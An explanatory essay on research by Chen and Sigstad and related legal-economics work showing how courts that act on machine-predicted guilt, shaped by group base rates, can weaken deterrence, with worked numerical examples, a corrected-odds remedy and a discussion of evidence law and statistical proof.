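Chen and Sigstad show that at most two other equilibria can exist. The share of people who offend is highest when the learned base rate is 0 or 100%. As the base rate rises from 0, this share falls steadily until the base rate equals k, then rises again. The example has an equilibrium near 47%, where a person with a medium finding has exactly a 90% chance of being guilty and the court punishes just enough of these people to keep the rate there. This equilibrium is unstable because if slightly more people offend, the court starts punishing after every medium finding, only 5% offend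 in the next round, and the collapse follows.

Other groups can settle at a lower crime rate. If 30% of people in the example instead gained more than 4.95 months' worth and 10% gained more than 8.55, a base rate of 30% would reproduce itself. If it drifted to 35%, it would return to 30% in the next round. Chen and Sigstad find that such equilibria can be stable when few people are close to indifferent between offending and complying. In this group, 20% have gains between 4.95 and 8.55 months, compared with 55% in the first group.

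Even here, a large enough shock would upset the balance. If a temporary police campaign cut the base rate to 5%, the retrained court would stop punishing and the whole group would offend. Two groups with identical gains could therefore end up with base rates of 30% and 100% only because their histories differ. Jung and colleagues mention older economic models of hiring, by Coate and Loury and by Foster and Vohra, in which employers' self-confirming beliefs can likewise lead to different outcomes for identical populations.

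Deterrence is weakest when the model can predict people's gains from crime from fixed characteristics. If all people of one type have the same gain and face the same incentive, they all make the same choice, so the base rate for each type is either practically zero or 100%. Types that obey the law are then never punished and types that offend always are, whatever any one person does, so nobody has a reason to comply. The only equilibrium is for everyone to offend. No real data set is that revealing, but the split into a 2% half and a 58% half comes closer to this case.

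### Whether foresight would solve the problem

Chen and Sigstad's machine doesn't account for how people will react. Penn and Patty (2025) show in *Classification in Equilibrium* that even a designer who anticipates these reactions can weaken deterrence if the designer cares only about accuracy. In one of their examples, 16% of people would comply without any outside incentive. The designer commits to a rule that rewards people based on a noisy signal, which tends to be higher for those who comply.

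If the designer rewards people with high signals, he can classify at most 85% of people correctly, and 91% then comply. He can reach 87% accuracy by rewarding only people with very low signals, because this discourages compliance so much that only 7% comply, and he is usually right to assume that a person hasn't complied. People are hardest to classify when half of them comply, so a designer gains accuracy by making compliance either very common or very rare.

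This example shows that a court can raise its accuracy by making people behave worse, even when it understands exactly what it is doing. Penn and Patty prove that this cannot happen when a court pursues certain goals other than accuracy. The example is not a forecast, since no court would openly reward people for looking guilty.

### Earlier work on accurate courts and Bayesian juries

Since Becker, economists have often treated potential offenders as rational people who compare the payoffs of obeying and breaking the law. In *Modeling crime response to deterrence*, the justice system tries to influence that choice through the standard of proof and the severity of punishment.

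Chen and Sigstad cite Kaplow and Shavell (1994) for the early view that more accurate courts deter better. This sounds like the opposite of their own conclusion, but the two are compatible. The incentive to comply equals

sentence × (1 − share of guilty people acquitted − share of innocent people punished).

Better evidence can lower both shares in every group, which raises the incentive. Better knowledge of base rates lowers the total harm from errors but can raise one of the shares within a group. When the model separated the two halves in the example above, the share of guilty people acquitted in the 2% half rose from 50% to 100%. So a DNA test and a neighbourhood crime statistic might improve a court's accuracy by the same amount but have opposite effects on deterrence.

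Lando (2002) and Demougin and Fluet (2006), among others, later argued that judges should therefore disregard their prior beliefs about a defendant's guilt. Chen and Sigstad compare this to Holmström's 1979 work on employment contracts. A firm that pays bonuses for good results has to withhold them after bad results, even if it knows the employee worked hard and was unlucky, because otherwise he would have had no reason to work. A court faces the same problem when there is strong evidence against a member of a group that almost never offends. Innocence may still be the best guess, but if the court always acquitted in such cases, no one in the group would be deterred.

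Human jurors who reason well create the same problem as the machine. Friedman and Wickelgren (2006), in *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence*, find that with imperfectly informed Bayesian jurors, crime can't fall below a certain rate, however severe the punishment. In the example with three findings, that minimum is about 8.3%. Below it, jurors who require 90% certainty would never convict. Longer sentences wouldn't help, because the expected punishment would still be zero.

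Friedman and Wickelgren find that better evidence lowers the floor. If only 0.1% of innocent people produced a strong finding, instead of 0.5%, the floor in the example would drop to about 1.8%. A higher threshold for prosecution also lowers it, presumably because jurors then expect defendants to be guilty more often. Suppose 5% of people offend and prosecutors charge only people whom a witness picks out, which happens to 60% of the guilty and 10% of the innocent. About 24% of defendants are then guilty. Jurors who know this will convict on a strong finding from other evidence, so an offender's chance of conviction rises from zero to 30%, while an innocent person's chance is 0.05%.

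Juries can also be too harsh to deter well. Schrag and Scotchmer (1994), in *Crime and Prejudice*, argue that a jury is more lenient than would be best for deterrence if it minds wrongful convictions at least as much as wrongful acquittals. But a jury prejudiced against habitual criminals is much less concerned about convicting them wrongly, and may weaken deterrence by being too punitive. In the example, when defendants have a base rate of 90%, a weak finding leaves a 49% chance of guilt. A jury that requires 90% certainty acquits after such a finding, and the gap is 0.855. A prejudiced jury that requires only 40% convicts everyone, so a former offender gains nothing by reforming.

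Chen and Sigstad's machine can be just as harsh without any prejudice if the base rate of guilt is high enough. Removing bias from the data would not prevent this, because the machine would be estimating the chance of guilt correctly.

### How far the assumptions hold

Training data are never perfect, and how they fall short could matter a great deal. A model normally learns from verdicts, which can be wrong, in cases that somebody chose to bring. *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022), which tested models that predict criminal charges in China, could include only a subset of innocent cases because few criminal cases were public. If convictions dominate the records, a model will learn too high a base rate. A rate of 99% is quite possible in a collection of past judgments, though it would be hard to believe for a neighbourhood. A court using a model trained on such records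 would be close to the bottom row of the table of base rates, even for people who rarely offend.

The basic model also assumes that the court receives evidence about everyone, but in practice police decide whom to investigate. Jung and colleagues add police officers who want as many successful searches as possible. These officers concentrate on whichever group offends more, until both groups offend equally often. The incentive to comply then depends on both the chance of a search and the court's decision. The court still does best to require the same strength of evidence for both groups.

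The assumption that offenders are rational is only partly realistic. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, concludes that deterrence often does shape behaviour and that the perceived certainty of punishment matters most. But he reports that researchers consider it a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance. If so, a court that weakened deterrence would cause less extra crime than the model implies. A young man thinking of stealing from cars is unlikely to know the base rate for his age and neighbourhood, let alone how a model uses it, but he may notice that the court convicts his innocent friends as often as his guilty ones. A large employer with a legal department would probably work out the pattern much sooner.

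The most dramatic results also require that nearly everyone's decision to offend depends on incentives. Suppose instead that 10% of a group always offend, and that an incentive of 4.95 months is enough to deter everyone else. The base rate can't fall below 10%, so the court always punishes after a strong finding, and crime can settle at 10%. Chen and Sigstad exclude this outcome by assuming that the share who always offend is close to zero, which is less realistic for a group in which many people already steal.

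People who would never offend also change the outcome. If 70% of a group would never steal, the base rate can't rise above 30%, so the court never reaches the point of punishing everybody, and crime may swing up and down. If 4.95 months is enough to deter all but 5% of the group, crime falls to 5% while the court punishes after strong findings. Once the model is retrained, the court stops punishing and crime returns to 30%. Crime would swing less if the model learned from many years of cases at once, but a court that always punished after a strong finding could hold it at 5%.

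The assumption that evidence is unrelated to type fails in ordinary cases. A fingerprint inside a stolen car is strong evidence against most people, but much weaker evidence against someone who works at the car wash its owner uses. His job is a fixed characteristic, but a court that ignored it would overestimate the strength of the fingerprint evidence. Using his job to interpret the fingerprint is different from using it to guess his guilt from how often car-wash workers steal. Chen and Sigstad acknowledge the problem and leave it for future work.

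Jung and colleagues examine what happens when evidence differs between groups. The result depends on the largest gap the evidence allows between guilty and innocent people's chances of being punished. If that gap is the same for both groups, the best rule still gives them equal incentives to avoid crime, though not necessarily equal error rates. If the evidence is better for one group, the best rule gives that group a stronger incentive. Equalizing incentives would then require deliberately using the better evidence less well, and under some conditions this leads to more crime than requiring equal error rates would.

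### Settlements and the planned Brazilian study

Settlements are the most realistic case of a decision without a judge. Chen and Sigstad consider a plaintiff and a defendant who both rely on the same prediction, p, of the chance that the plaintiff would win. The loser of a trial pays its costs, and the parties split the saving from avoiding one equally. The settlement is

(damages + trial costs) × p − half the trial costs.

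With damages of $100,000 and trial costs of $20,000, each percentage point of predicted liability adds $1,200 to the settlement payment. Chen and Sigstad assume that a judge would establish the truth at trial, so a defendant who expected a trial would lose $120,000 by breaking the law. If the parties instead settle on predictions from the three findings, his expected loss from breaking the law is about $88,000 when the base rate is 50%, $64,000 when it is 5% and $9,000 when it is 99%. The incentive to obey the law shrinks when the base rate is very low or very high, as it does when a court uses a threshold. But it doesn't drop to zero at 5%, because even a modest rise in predicted liability raises the payment. Settlements may therefore weaken deterrence less abruptly than punishment above a threshold does.

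Chen and Sigstad planned to measure the problem in Brazilian labour disputes, where, anecdotally, firms want predictions to guide settlements. A legal intelligence company had access to 14 million lawsuits, including the briefs filed before each decision. The researchers intended to link these to employment records, which include the firm's size and sector and the worker's race, gender and job history. They would then compare predictions from all the data with predictions from selected parts of it.

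The test was whether the ratio of wrongful findings against firms to wrongful findings in their favour depended on fixed characteristics. Under the best rule that ignores those characteristics, the ratio shouldn't depend on them. The paper predicts that an unadjusted model would excuse more guilty firms among those likely to be guilty. This seems to be a mistake, because the paper's own cutoff implies the opposite. In the example with three findings, a guilty person escapes half the time when the base rate is 10% but only a tenth of the time when it is 50%. The study would measure errors against court decisions, which may be wrong. It could show that incentives differ between firms, but not whether they respond by breaking the law more often.

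In January 2022 the researchers expected to have results in time for a conference that June. The abstract by Sigstad and Chen (2022) in the conference programme still describes the study as a plan. Sigstad's website lists a paper with Chen, *Machine Learning and Incentives*, as work in progress, without a draft or Brazilian results.

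## Separating evidence of the act from facts about the person

When a court punishes on predicted guilt, every verdict depends partly on the base rate, α. Chen and Sigstad propose removing this influence by dividing the odds of guilt, α/(1 − α) × s, by the odds that the base rate implies, α/(1 − α). This leaves only s, the strength of the evidence, and the court can apply one cutoff for s to everyone.

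Suppose 5% of people like the defendant steal from cars, and the evidence against him has strength 100. The base rate implies odds of 1/19, so his odds of guilt are 100/19, a probability of 84%. A court that requires 90% acquits him. Dividing 100/19 by 1/19 removes the base rate and gives a corrected figure of 100. A court that convicts whenever this figure is above 9 convicts him.

When the base rate is 50%, the 90% rule already requires a cutoff of 9, so the corrected court treats every defendant as if half of the people like him were guilty. In Chen and Sigstad's model, the best rule that ignores fixed characteristics has this form, with a suitable cutoff and sentence. People in a law-abiding group again risk punishment if they offend, and people in a group where nearly everyone offends can again avoid punishment by obeying the law.

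### What the correction costs

The court has to convict some people who are less likely to be guilty than its old standard required. The table uses the three findings from the earlier example, which have strengths of 100, 10 and about 0.1.

| Base rate | Chance of guilt after a strong finding | After a medium finding | After a weak finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 84% | 34% | 0.5% |
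| 50% | 99% | 91% | 9% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 91% |

Under the 90% rule, the court convicts wherever the table shows a probability of guilt above 90%. With the corrected cutoff of 9, it convicts after every strong or medium finding and acquits after every weak one. At a base rate of 5%, it convicts some people who are only 34% likely to be guilty, and at 99% it acquits people who are 91% likely to be guilty. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 5%, the court would punish 45 guilty people and about 43 innocent ones.

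A cutoff of 50 would spare most of the innocent, but the court would then need longer sentences to deter equally well. People with a strong finding against them are also less likely to be guilty as deterrence succeeds. At a base rate of 1%, half of them are innocent, and if practically everyone obeyed the law, practically everyone the court punished would be innocent. The court would still have to punish them, because the threat works only if people expect the court to carry it out.

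Retributivists, who think that only people who deserve punishment should receive it, will find this hard to accept. *Deterrence, Retributivism, and the Law of Evidence* (Bierschbach and Stein, 2007) argues that they mostly have no strong view on how to trade wrongful convictions against wrongful acquittals, so lawmakers can adjust the rules of proof to help deterrence. In most jurisdictions, for example, the prosecution must disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt, but a defendant who pleads insanity or duress must prove it himself. Bierschbach and Stein read this as a concession to deterrence, since such excuses do little to deter crime. The corrected rule goes further than trading one error for the other, because a court could reduce both by convicting some of the people in the table who are 91% likely to be guilty instead of an equal number who are 34% likely. A retributivist could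 therefore accept Bierschbach and Stein's compromise and still object to the corrected rule.

### Why training on evidence alone is not enough

A model trained only on evidence of the act can't give two people different predictions because of their age or neighbourhood, but its predictions still depend on the overall crime rate in its training data. A court that requires 90% certainty would acquit everybody if that rate were 5% and convict everybody if it were 99%.

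Such a court treats groups alike, but the whole population can now lose its reason to comply, just as individual groups did before. Chen and Sigstad find that retraining the algorithm can again make low crime rates unstable.

The remedy is again to divide, this time by the odds of guilt in the whole population. If the training data come from court records in which guilty people are over-represented, dividing also cancels out this excess, because it raises both sets of odds by the same factor. This holds as long as the guilty and innocent people in the records are otherwise typical.

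### Why a predictive model cannot sort the facts itself

All this assumes that somebody has already separated the evidence from the fixed characteristics. Suppose that in past cases, witnesses saw 60% of the guilty men and 10% of the innocent men beside the car, and that the same percentages of each group lived on a certain street. The two facts are equally useful for prediction, since each multiplies the odds of guilt by 6. But if a guilty man had stayed home that night, the witness would probably not have seen him by the car, while his address would have been the same.

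The records contain only what the police found after each man had made his choice. What they would have found if he had chosen differently is a causal question, and more cases would only make the estimates of 60% and 10% more precise. Chen and Sigstad conclude that an algorithm can't determine this without experimental data or strong assumptions. A court can hardly get experimental data, because that would require randomly assigning people to commit thefts.

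People can often answer the question because they know how the facts came about. Chen and Sigstad expect annotators to recognise race, neighbourhood and education as fixed characteristics, and experienced judges to list clear examples of evidence. Much of a case file would probably stay unlabelled. For example, a screwdriver in the man's pocket is evidence if he brought it to break a car window, but if he is an electrician, he may have been carrying it anyway.

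### Three ways to use partly labelled data

The most cautious approach is to train only on facts that people have labelled as evidence, and then divide the predicted odds of guilt by the population odds. This works only if the labelled facts capture everything relevant, so that defendants with the same labelled evidence have equally strong evidence overall. Suppose a fingerprint with strength 20 is labelled, but a phone record that puts the defendant at home is not. If the phone record is a tenth as common among guilty people as among innocent ones, and independent of the fingerprint, the full evidence has a strength of only 2, but the court sees 20 and convicts him. Chen and Sigstad think it highly unlikely that anyone would label all the relevant evidence.

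A second approach removes only the known fixed characteristics and trains the model on everything else, which loses less evidence. This fails if the remaining data contain proxies for what was removed, and they nearly always do. Chen and Sigstad give the example of a model that reconstructs skin colour from neighbourhood. If the annotators removed neighbourhood as well, the model might use the name of the police station that handled the case instead. The group's base rate then affects the prediction again, and its influence is harder to notice than before.

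Chen and Sigstad prefer to let the model use all the data and to correct its output afterwards. The court calculates

odds of guilt given all the data ÷ odds of guilt given the known fixed characteristics

and convicts if the result is above the cutoff. The correction works if, among people with the same known characteristics, the remaining fixed characteristics are unrelated to how much they would gain from the offence. The court doesn't need a complete list, because correcting for one characteristic also corrects for anything perfectly correlated with it. It can take the known characteristics from structured records, such as employment data, which are easier to interpret than a model's numerical representation of a legal brief.

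An invented case shows how this can fail. The court knows a man's age and neighbourhood, which imply a base rate of 5%. The files also mention old debts, which a fifth of people of his age and neighbourhood have. Those with debts have more to gain from stealing, and 20% of them steal, compared with 1.25% of the others. The same evidence, with strength 10, gives a corrected figure of 47.5 for a man with debts and 2.4 for a man without. With a cutoff of 9, the court convicts the first and acquits the second, although it meant to treat them alike. If it had included debts among the known characteristics, both men would have had a figure of 10.

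Nobody can check directly whether a court has included enough characteristics, because gains from crime can't be observed. Equal gains may not be enough either. If earlier courts were harsher towards people with debts, those people faced different incentives and may have offended at a different rate for that reason alone.

The third approach does have an advantage when the same evidence means different things for different people. If the known characteristics include that a man works at the car wash, the division leaves how strongly a fingerprint counts as evidence against someone with that job, which is what the court should want to know. A model trained only on labelled evidence would give the fingerprint its average strength across all defendants.

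Because none of the three is guaranteed to work, Chen and Sigstad want any tool that guides legal decisions to show, in readable form, what it has identified as evidence. A lawyer or judge could then notice, for example, that the tool had treated a police station as evidence.

### The rule against character evidence

American courts already withhold some facts about the person from juries. Rule 404 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using evidence of someone's character or past acts to show that he acted in character on a particular occasion. If the 21-year-old accused of stealing from cars went to trial under this rule, the prosecutor couldn't use his earlier conviction to argue that he is the sort of man who steals. At bail, however, that conviction adds a point to his new-arrest score.

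The usual defence of the rule is that jurors would give a record too much weight, or punish the defendant for his past. Fisher (2023), in *Truth, Reason, Justice, and Evidence Law*, discusses this defence and two others. One is that trials would take longer if the parties also argued about old events. The other is that people judge by resemblance to a type and neglect base rates, as psychology experiments show. In one study that Fisher cites, only 40.9% of 159 judges answered a statistical question of this kind correctly. These defences are much weaker when a well-calibrated model evaluates the record, because it would give the record the right weight and add almost no time to the trial.

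A defence that Sanchirico proposed in 2001 would also apply to the model. When a man is deciding whether to steal, his record already exists. Suppose a jury that doesn't know about it would convict him 90% of the time if he is guilty and 5% if he is innocent, while a jury that knows would convict him 95% and 40% of the time. Knowing about the record reduces the difference in conviction rates between guilt and innocence from 85 percentage points to 55, so the theft adds less to his expected punishment. Fisher suggests that this might also begin to explain why courts that exclude a record at trial consider it at sentencing, if the verdict matters more for deterrence than the sentence.

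Sanchirico's argument is about what a jury may hear, whereas Lando wanted judges to disregard their own prior beliefs, as did Demougin and Fluet. Demougin and Fluet also show that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can deter best if rules of evidence keep the wrong information from the court.

Rule 404 alone doesn't achieve this, because jurors still have beliefs about how common the offence is. If they think it is rare enough, they will acquit even when the evidence is strong. The same problem arises when a court uses a model based only on evidence but forgets to divide the model's odds by the population odds.

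The rule also has exceptions, which *Character Evidence as a Conduit for Implicit Bias* (Bavli, 2023) describes as having "all but swallowed the rule". In sexual assault cases, Rule 413 lets prosecutors use other assaults to show a propensity. Rule 404 itself allows past acts to prove such things as motive, intent or knowledge. Courts regularly admit earlier drug dealing to prove that a defendant intended to deal this time, which is hard to distinguish from arguing that he is a dealer by character.

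Jurors can also see the defendant and hear his accent. Bavli argues that prejudices about such things influence jurors relatively little while they are deciding whether he did a particular act, but much more once a court invites them to assess his character. If so, excluding his record helps keep other fixed characteristics out of the verdict. Removing a characteristic from a model's data, by contrast, usually leaves its proxies as influential as before.

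### Convicting people from statistics

Philosophers draw much the same distinction when they ask whether a court may find someone guilty or liable from statistics alone. In a standard example, a bus causes harm, and a witness who is about 70% reliable says it belonged to the Blue Bus Company. Courts accept such testimony. In a second version, there is no witness, but the company owns 70% of the buses in the area. In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) say that the law typically refuses to find the company liable on that basis, although the chance of a mistake is the same.

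Their explanation begins with a property they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who concludes from million-to-one odds that her lottery ticket lost would believe this even if it had won. If she had instead read the winning numbers in a newspaper, a win would probably have changed her mind. The witness's testimony is sensitive in this way, but the company's market share is not, because it would have been the same whichever bus caused the harm.

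But Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They ask which criminal justice system a parent would choose for her children, one whose courts convict only when they know the defendant is guilty, or one whose courts don't meet that standard but convict fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism.

Sensitivity is valuable to a court, they argue, because of its effect on incentives. John is outside a stadium, deciding whether to buy a ticket or sneak in. If 98% of the people inside sneaked in and courts convict on that figure, John will be convicted even if he pays. If the figure is low, it will help to clear him even if he sneaks in. Either way, he might as well sneak in. The corrected-odds rule also gives this evidence no weight. The statistic implies odds of guilt of 49, and so does the base rate, so dividing one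 by the other leaves 1, the strength of useless evidence.

Dahlman (2020), in *Naked statistical evidence and incentives for lawful conduct*, compares several explanations of what is wrong with such verdicts and also favours the one based on incentives. Hawthorne, Isaacs and Sridharan (2021), in *Statistical evidence and incentives in the law*, examine incentives in civil cases and point out that a legal system that reliably penalised the right people could still be problematic because it encouraged bad behaviour.

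Deterrence makes the choice between two systems harder. A parent in a law-abiding neighbourhood might have to choose between a court that almost never convicts anyone there and a corrected court that convicts more innocent people but leaves fewer thieves at large. She would have to weigh her child's risk of a wrongful conviction against the risk of becoming a victim of theft, and it is not obvious that deterrence should take priority.

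Enoch and colleagues concede that real incentives are more complicated than John's. Other evidence could restore some of his incentive to pay, since he might keep his ticket as proof or a camera might film him climbing the fence. For many crimes, a person who decides against the act knows that no crime will take place, so statistics can't convict him of it. Their argument is stronger for offences that other people will commit anyway, like sneaking into a stadium or stealing from cars in certain districts. Allowing a criminal record as evidence also gives people another reason not to acquire one, though it weakens the incentive to obey the law for those who already have one. Evidence of motive is awkward for their argument because a motive usually exists before the crime, yet few people object when courts rely on it.

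Pardo disputes the philosophical part of the account, arguing that safety is what matters in law. Safety roughly means that the court could not easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre (2019) respond in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* by questioning why a court should value safety. The incentive argument doesn't depend on who is right, only on whether breaking the law changes a person's chance of punishment.

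Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, reject the debate's premise that American law has a general aversion to statistics. They argue that reliable statistics alone can support a verdict, and that philosophers have invented a puzzle from strange hypothetical cases. They also find the deterrence argument unconvincing and see no use in distinguishing traces of an act from other evidence. DNA at a crime scene is a trace, they note, but it proves little until someone knows how common the profile is in the population.

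They may be right about what American courts do, but that doesn't settle what courts should do if they want to deter crime. The DNA example is also weaker than it looks. If one innocent person in a million would match the sample, that frequency is the probability of a match if the defendant is innocent, so it belongs in the strength of the evidence. It doesn't measure how many people like the defendant commit crimes. A court can therefore use population statistics to interpret a trace while refusing to use the base rate of guilt. Enoch and colleagues accept DNA evidence for a related reason, which is that an innocent man's DNA would probably not have been at the scene.

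At least one American appeal court has rejected statistics about other people as evidence of what a defendant did. Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin into the United States eight times, and the trial court estimated the total amount by multiplying what he carried on the last trip by eight. The appeal court rejected this estimate and sent the case back, and the prosecution returned with data on other smugglers caught at the same airport. The appeal court rejected the data too, because they described drug trafficking in general and not what Shonubi had done.

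Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, discusses this case and interprets the right to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. On this reading, the state may not impose extra burdens on some people because others like them have broken the law. The right can't simply be to a more personalised decision, because an algorithm that uses hundreds of facts about a man is already highly personalised. Jorgensen accepts predictions in principle if people can know in advance which facts count against them and can deliberately avoid them. Any burdens they can't avoid must be fairly distributed or outweighed by benefits to the same people. In Jorgensen's view, this rules out the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions and in policing street crime, but might allow their use against white-collar crime.

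This test and the corrected-odds rule would exclude different facts. Suppose regulators announce that they treat a certain pattern of share trading as suspicious. A trader can avoid the pattern, so Jorgensen's test might allow a court to count it against him. But if traders would follow the pattern whether or not they committed fraud, it is not evidence of the act, and the correction should remove it. Conversely, a model might find that fraud leaves an obscure trace in a firm's phone records. The corrected rule would count the trace as evidence, but Jorgensen would object if traders had no way of knowing that it could be used against them.

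## How the judge's own information changes the incentive to comply

Most courts that used predicted guilt would still have a judge, and she may find out things that the model's data don't contain. A man thinking of stealing from a car must then consider what she might discover as well as what the model would predict. Chen and Sigstad discuss this case only informally, and in 2022 they described a formal treatment as ongoing work. They point out that a judge can sometimes establish the truth without help, effort or expense, and the prediction will not influence her when she can. In many other cases she will probably rely on it at least partly, and the problems of a court without a judge are likely to return. How serious they are depends on what she wants and how she combines the prediction with her own information.

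The paper has since gained two authors, including Choi, whose July curriculum vitae lists it as a working draft by Chen, Choi, Sigstad and Vunikili (Choi, 2026). According to its abstract, the new version uses more than 200,000 Brazilian labour cases to measure how much several predictive models treat people differently because of their group's base rate. The abstract gives no numerical results and mentions no formal model of the judge. The illustration below extends the 2022 model and is not a published result.

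### Adding a judge to the model

Suppose the judge investigates every case and learns the truth in a share q of them, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent. She rules correctly in those cases and follows predicted guilt in the rest. Let the punishment be 1, and let G be the incentive to comply in a court that relies on predicted guilt alone. In the earlier example with three findings, G was 0.855 for a group with a base rate of 50% and zero for groups with base rates of 5% and 99%.

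When the judge learns the truth, she punishes the guilty and acquits the innocent, so the incentive is 1. When she doesn't, it is G. Overall,

incentive to comply = q + (1 − q) × G.

Suppose that without a model, the judge acquits whenever she can't establish the truth. The incentive to comply is then q, the probability that she learns the truth. Giving her predictions can't lower this incentive if q stays the same, but she may investigate less when she has a prediction. In the table, she learns the truth in 60% of cases without a model, and in either 60% or 30% with one.

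| Base rate | G | No model, q = 0.6 | Model, q = 0.6 | Model, q = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 0.495 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.855 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In the 50% group, the model strengthens the incentive to comply even if the judge learns the truth half as often as before. In the 5% and 99% groups, the model leaves the incentive unchanged if she investigates as much as before, and halves it if she cuts back so far that she learns the truth half as often. If q, her chance of learning the truth, falls from 0.6 to 0.3, people have less reason to comply than they had without the model wherever G is below 3/7, or about 0.43.

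The 5% and 99% groups have the same incentive to comply but very different outcomes. When q is 0.3, the court punishes 30% of offenders and no innocent people in the 5% group. In the 99% group, it punishes every offender and 70% of innocent people.

The comparison also depends on what the judge would do without a model. Some judges would convict on strong evidence even when they weren't certain. With q at 0.6, that creates an incentive to comply of 0.80 in every group (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.495). If such a judge starts to follow predicted guilt, the incentive in the 5% group drops to 0.60. She investigates as much as before, but she now acquits people in that group despite strong evidence because others like them rarely offend.

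The judge may be better at exposing the guilty than at clearing the innocent. Suppose she learns the truth about 60% of offenders but only 20% of innocent people. In the 5% group, she acquits when uncertain, so only exposing offenders adds to the incentive to comply, which is 0.60. In the 99% group, she punishes when uncertain, so only clearing innocent people adds to the incentive, which is 0.20.

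Private information counts towards q only if it is evidence of the act. A gang tattoo missing from the model's data would have been there whether or not the man stole, so a judge who relies on it is only using a more specific base rate. Her findings may also be wrong. If they are wrong one time in ten, for guilty and innocent people alike, she punishes 54% of the guilty and 6% of the innocent because of them, so they add 0.48 to the incentive instead of 0.60.

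### When everyone offends

In a court without a judge, a group in which everyone offends will keep offending. But a judge who keeps investigating would still clear a share q of any people who complied, so the incentive to comply is at least q times the sentence. With a ten-month sentence and q at 0.3, that minimum is three months. Everyone will keep offending only if each person's gain from offending is worth more than this minimum.

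The next table gives more invented figures for the group whose compliance collapsed when the model was retrained, showing how many of its members would offend at other levels of the incentive to comply.

| In uncertain cases, court punishes after | Incentive, q = 0.3 | Share who offend | Incentive, q = 0.6 | Share who offend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding, or any finding | 3.0 months | 85% | 6.0 months | 40% |
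| Strong findings | 6.5 months | 30% | 8.0 months | 10% |
| Strong or medium findings | 9.0 months | 4% | 9.4 months | 2% |

Suppose the whole group offends at first. With q at 0.6, the judge's investigations alone create an incentive of six months, and 40% offend in the next round. After retraining, the court punishes people in uncertain cases only when the findings are strong. The share who offend drops to 10% and stays there.

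With q at 0.3, 85% offend in the next round. The court then punishes after medium findings too, and only 4% offend. At a base rate of 4%, the model no longer supports punishment in any uncertain case, so 85% offend again and the cycle repeats. The judge prevents a permanent collapse but not large swings in offending. If the same group had started with an offending rate of 30%, the rate would have stayed there.

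Crime can also fall to nearly zero. If q is 0.6 and nobody has a gain worth more than six months, everyone complies even though the court acquits in every uncertain case. Longer sentences can also push crime below the floor that Friedman and Wickelgren found for Bayesian jurors. If a judge learns the truth in 30% of cases, a 20-month sentence creates an incentive to comply worth at least six months.

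### Four judges

These results assume that q stays the same however confident the model is. Whether that assumption holds depends on what the judge wants. The next table compares four judges, each of whom could learn the truth in 60% of cases if she investigated them all.

| What the judge wants | Incentive at 5% base rate | At 50% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Deterrence | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
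| Less work | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| No reversals | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.20 |

A judge who aims for accuracy investigates every case and follows the algorithm's prediction of guilt when she remains unsure. She makes as few errors as her information allows, but her rulings give people with very high or very low predicted guilt less reason to comply than people in the middle.

The deterrence-minded judge discounts the base rate. In uncertain cases she applies the corrected-odds rule with a cutoff of 9, so every group faces the same incentive. However, she punishes more innocent people than the accuracy-minded judge does. Among 1,000 people with a base rate of 5%, she punishes about 17 innocent people and acquits 2 offenders, while the accuracy-minded judge punishes no innocent people and acquits 20 offenders.

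Chen and Sigstad suggest that a judge who knows the crime rate among similar defendants might make this correction informally, but she would need to know that rate quite accurately. After a medium finding, a man from the 5% group has a predicted guilt of 34%, and the correction gives 10, so she convicts. If she wrongly believed the rate was 10%, she would get 4.7 and acquit. A tool could save her from guessing the rate by showing two predictions, one from all the data and one from fixed characteristics alone. She could also use predictions only where she thinks they improve deterrence, though Chen and Sigstad note that she might accept weaker deterrence to save effort.

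The table assumes that q falls to 0.3 in every group for the judge who wants less work. In practice, she would probably investigate only when the result could change her ruling. In the 5% group, she might investigate only after a strong finding, which half of offenders produce. If she then learns the truth 60% of the time, the incentive is again 0.30. But if only one person in 1,000 offends, even a strong finding raises the chance of guilt to only 9%, so she may acquit without investigating, and if practically everyone offends, she may convict without investigating. Her q then falls to zero in the groups where predictions alone give people no reason to comply, and the outcome in which everyone offends becomes possible again.

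A court could prevent this by making the judge investigate a random share of cases, whatever the model predicts. If investigations succeed 60% of the time, investigating a random half of cases would keep the incentive to comply at 0.30 or more. The judge would probably find this frustrating, because nearly every investigation in the extreme groups would confirm the prediction.

The judge who fears reversal may investigate diligently and still not act on what she learns. The table assumes that she learns the truth in 60% of cases but can prove it to a higher court in only a third of those. In all other cases she follows the prediction, because she can defend that ruling. An innocent person in the 99% group then has an 80% chance of punishment, and in half of the cases where she punishes such a person, she knows he is innocent. Chen and Sigstad likewise expect predictions to do more harm when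 a judge wants to avoid reversals. This assumes that the higher court trusts predictions of guilt. If it reviewed only the strength of the evidence, fear of reversal would push her towards the rulings that deter best.

### The commitment problem

Even a judge who wants to deter crime may find her policy hard to keep. Convicting a man who is 34% likely to be guilty can't prevent the theft he may have already committed, and acquitting him will hardly change what other people expect from the courts. If she dislikes convicting innocent people even a little, she has a reason to make an exception for him, and the same reasoning applies to the next defendant. If she keeps making exceptions, her rulings will match those of the accuracy-minded judge, and once people notice the pattern, the incentive to comply in the 5% group will drop from 0.94 to 0.60.

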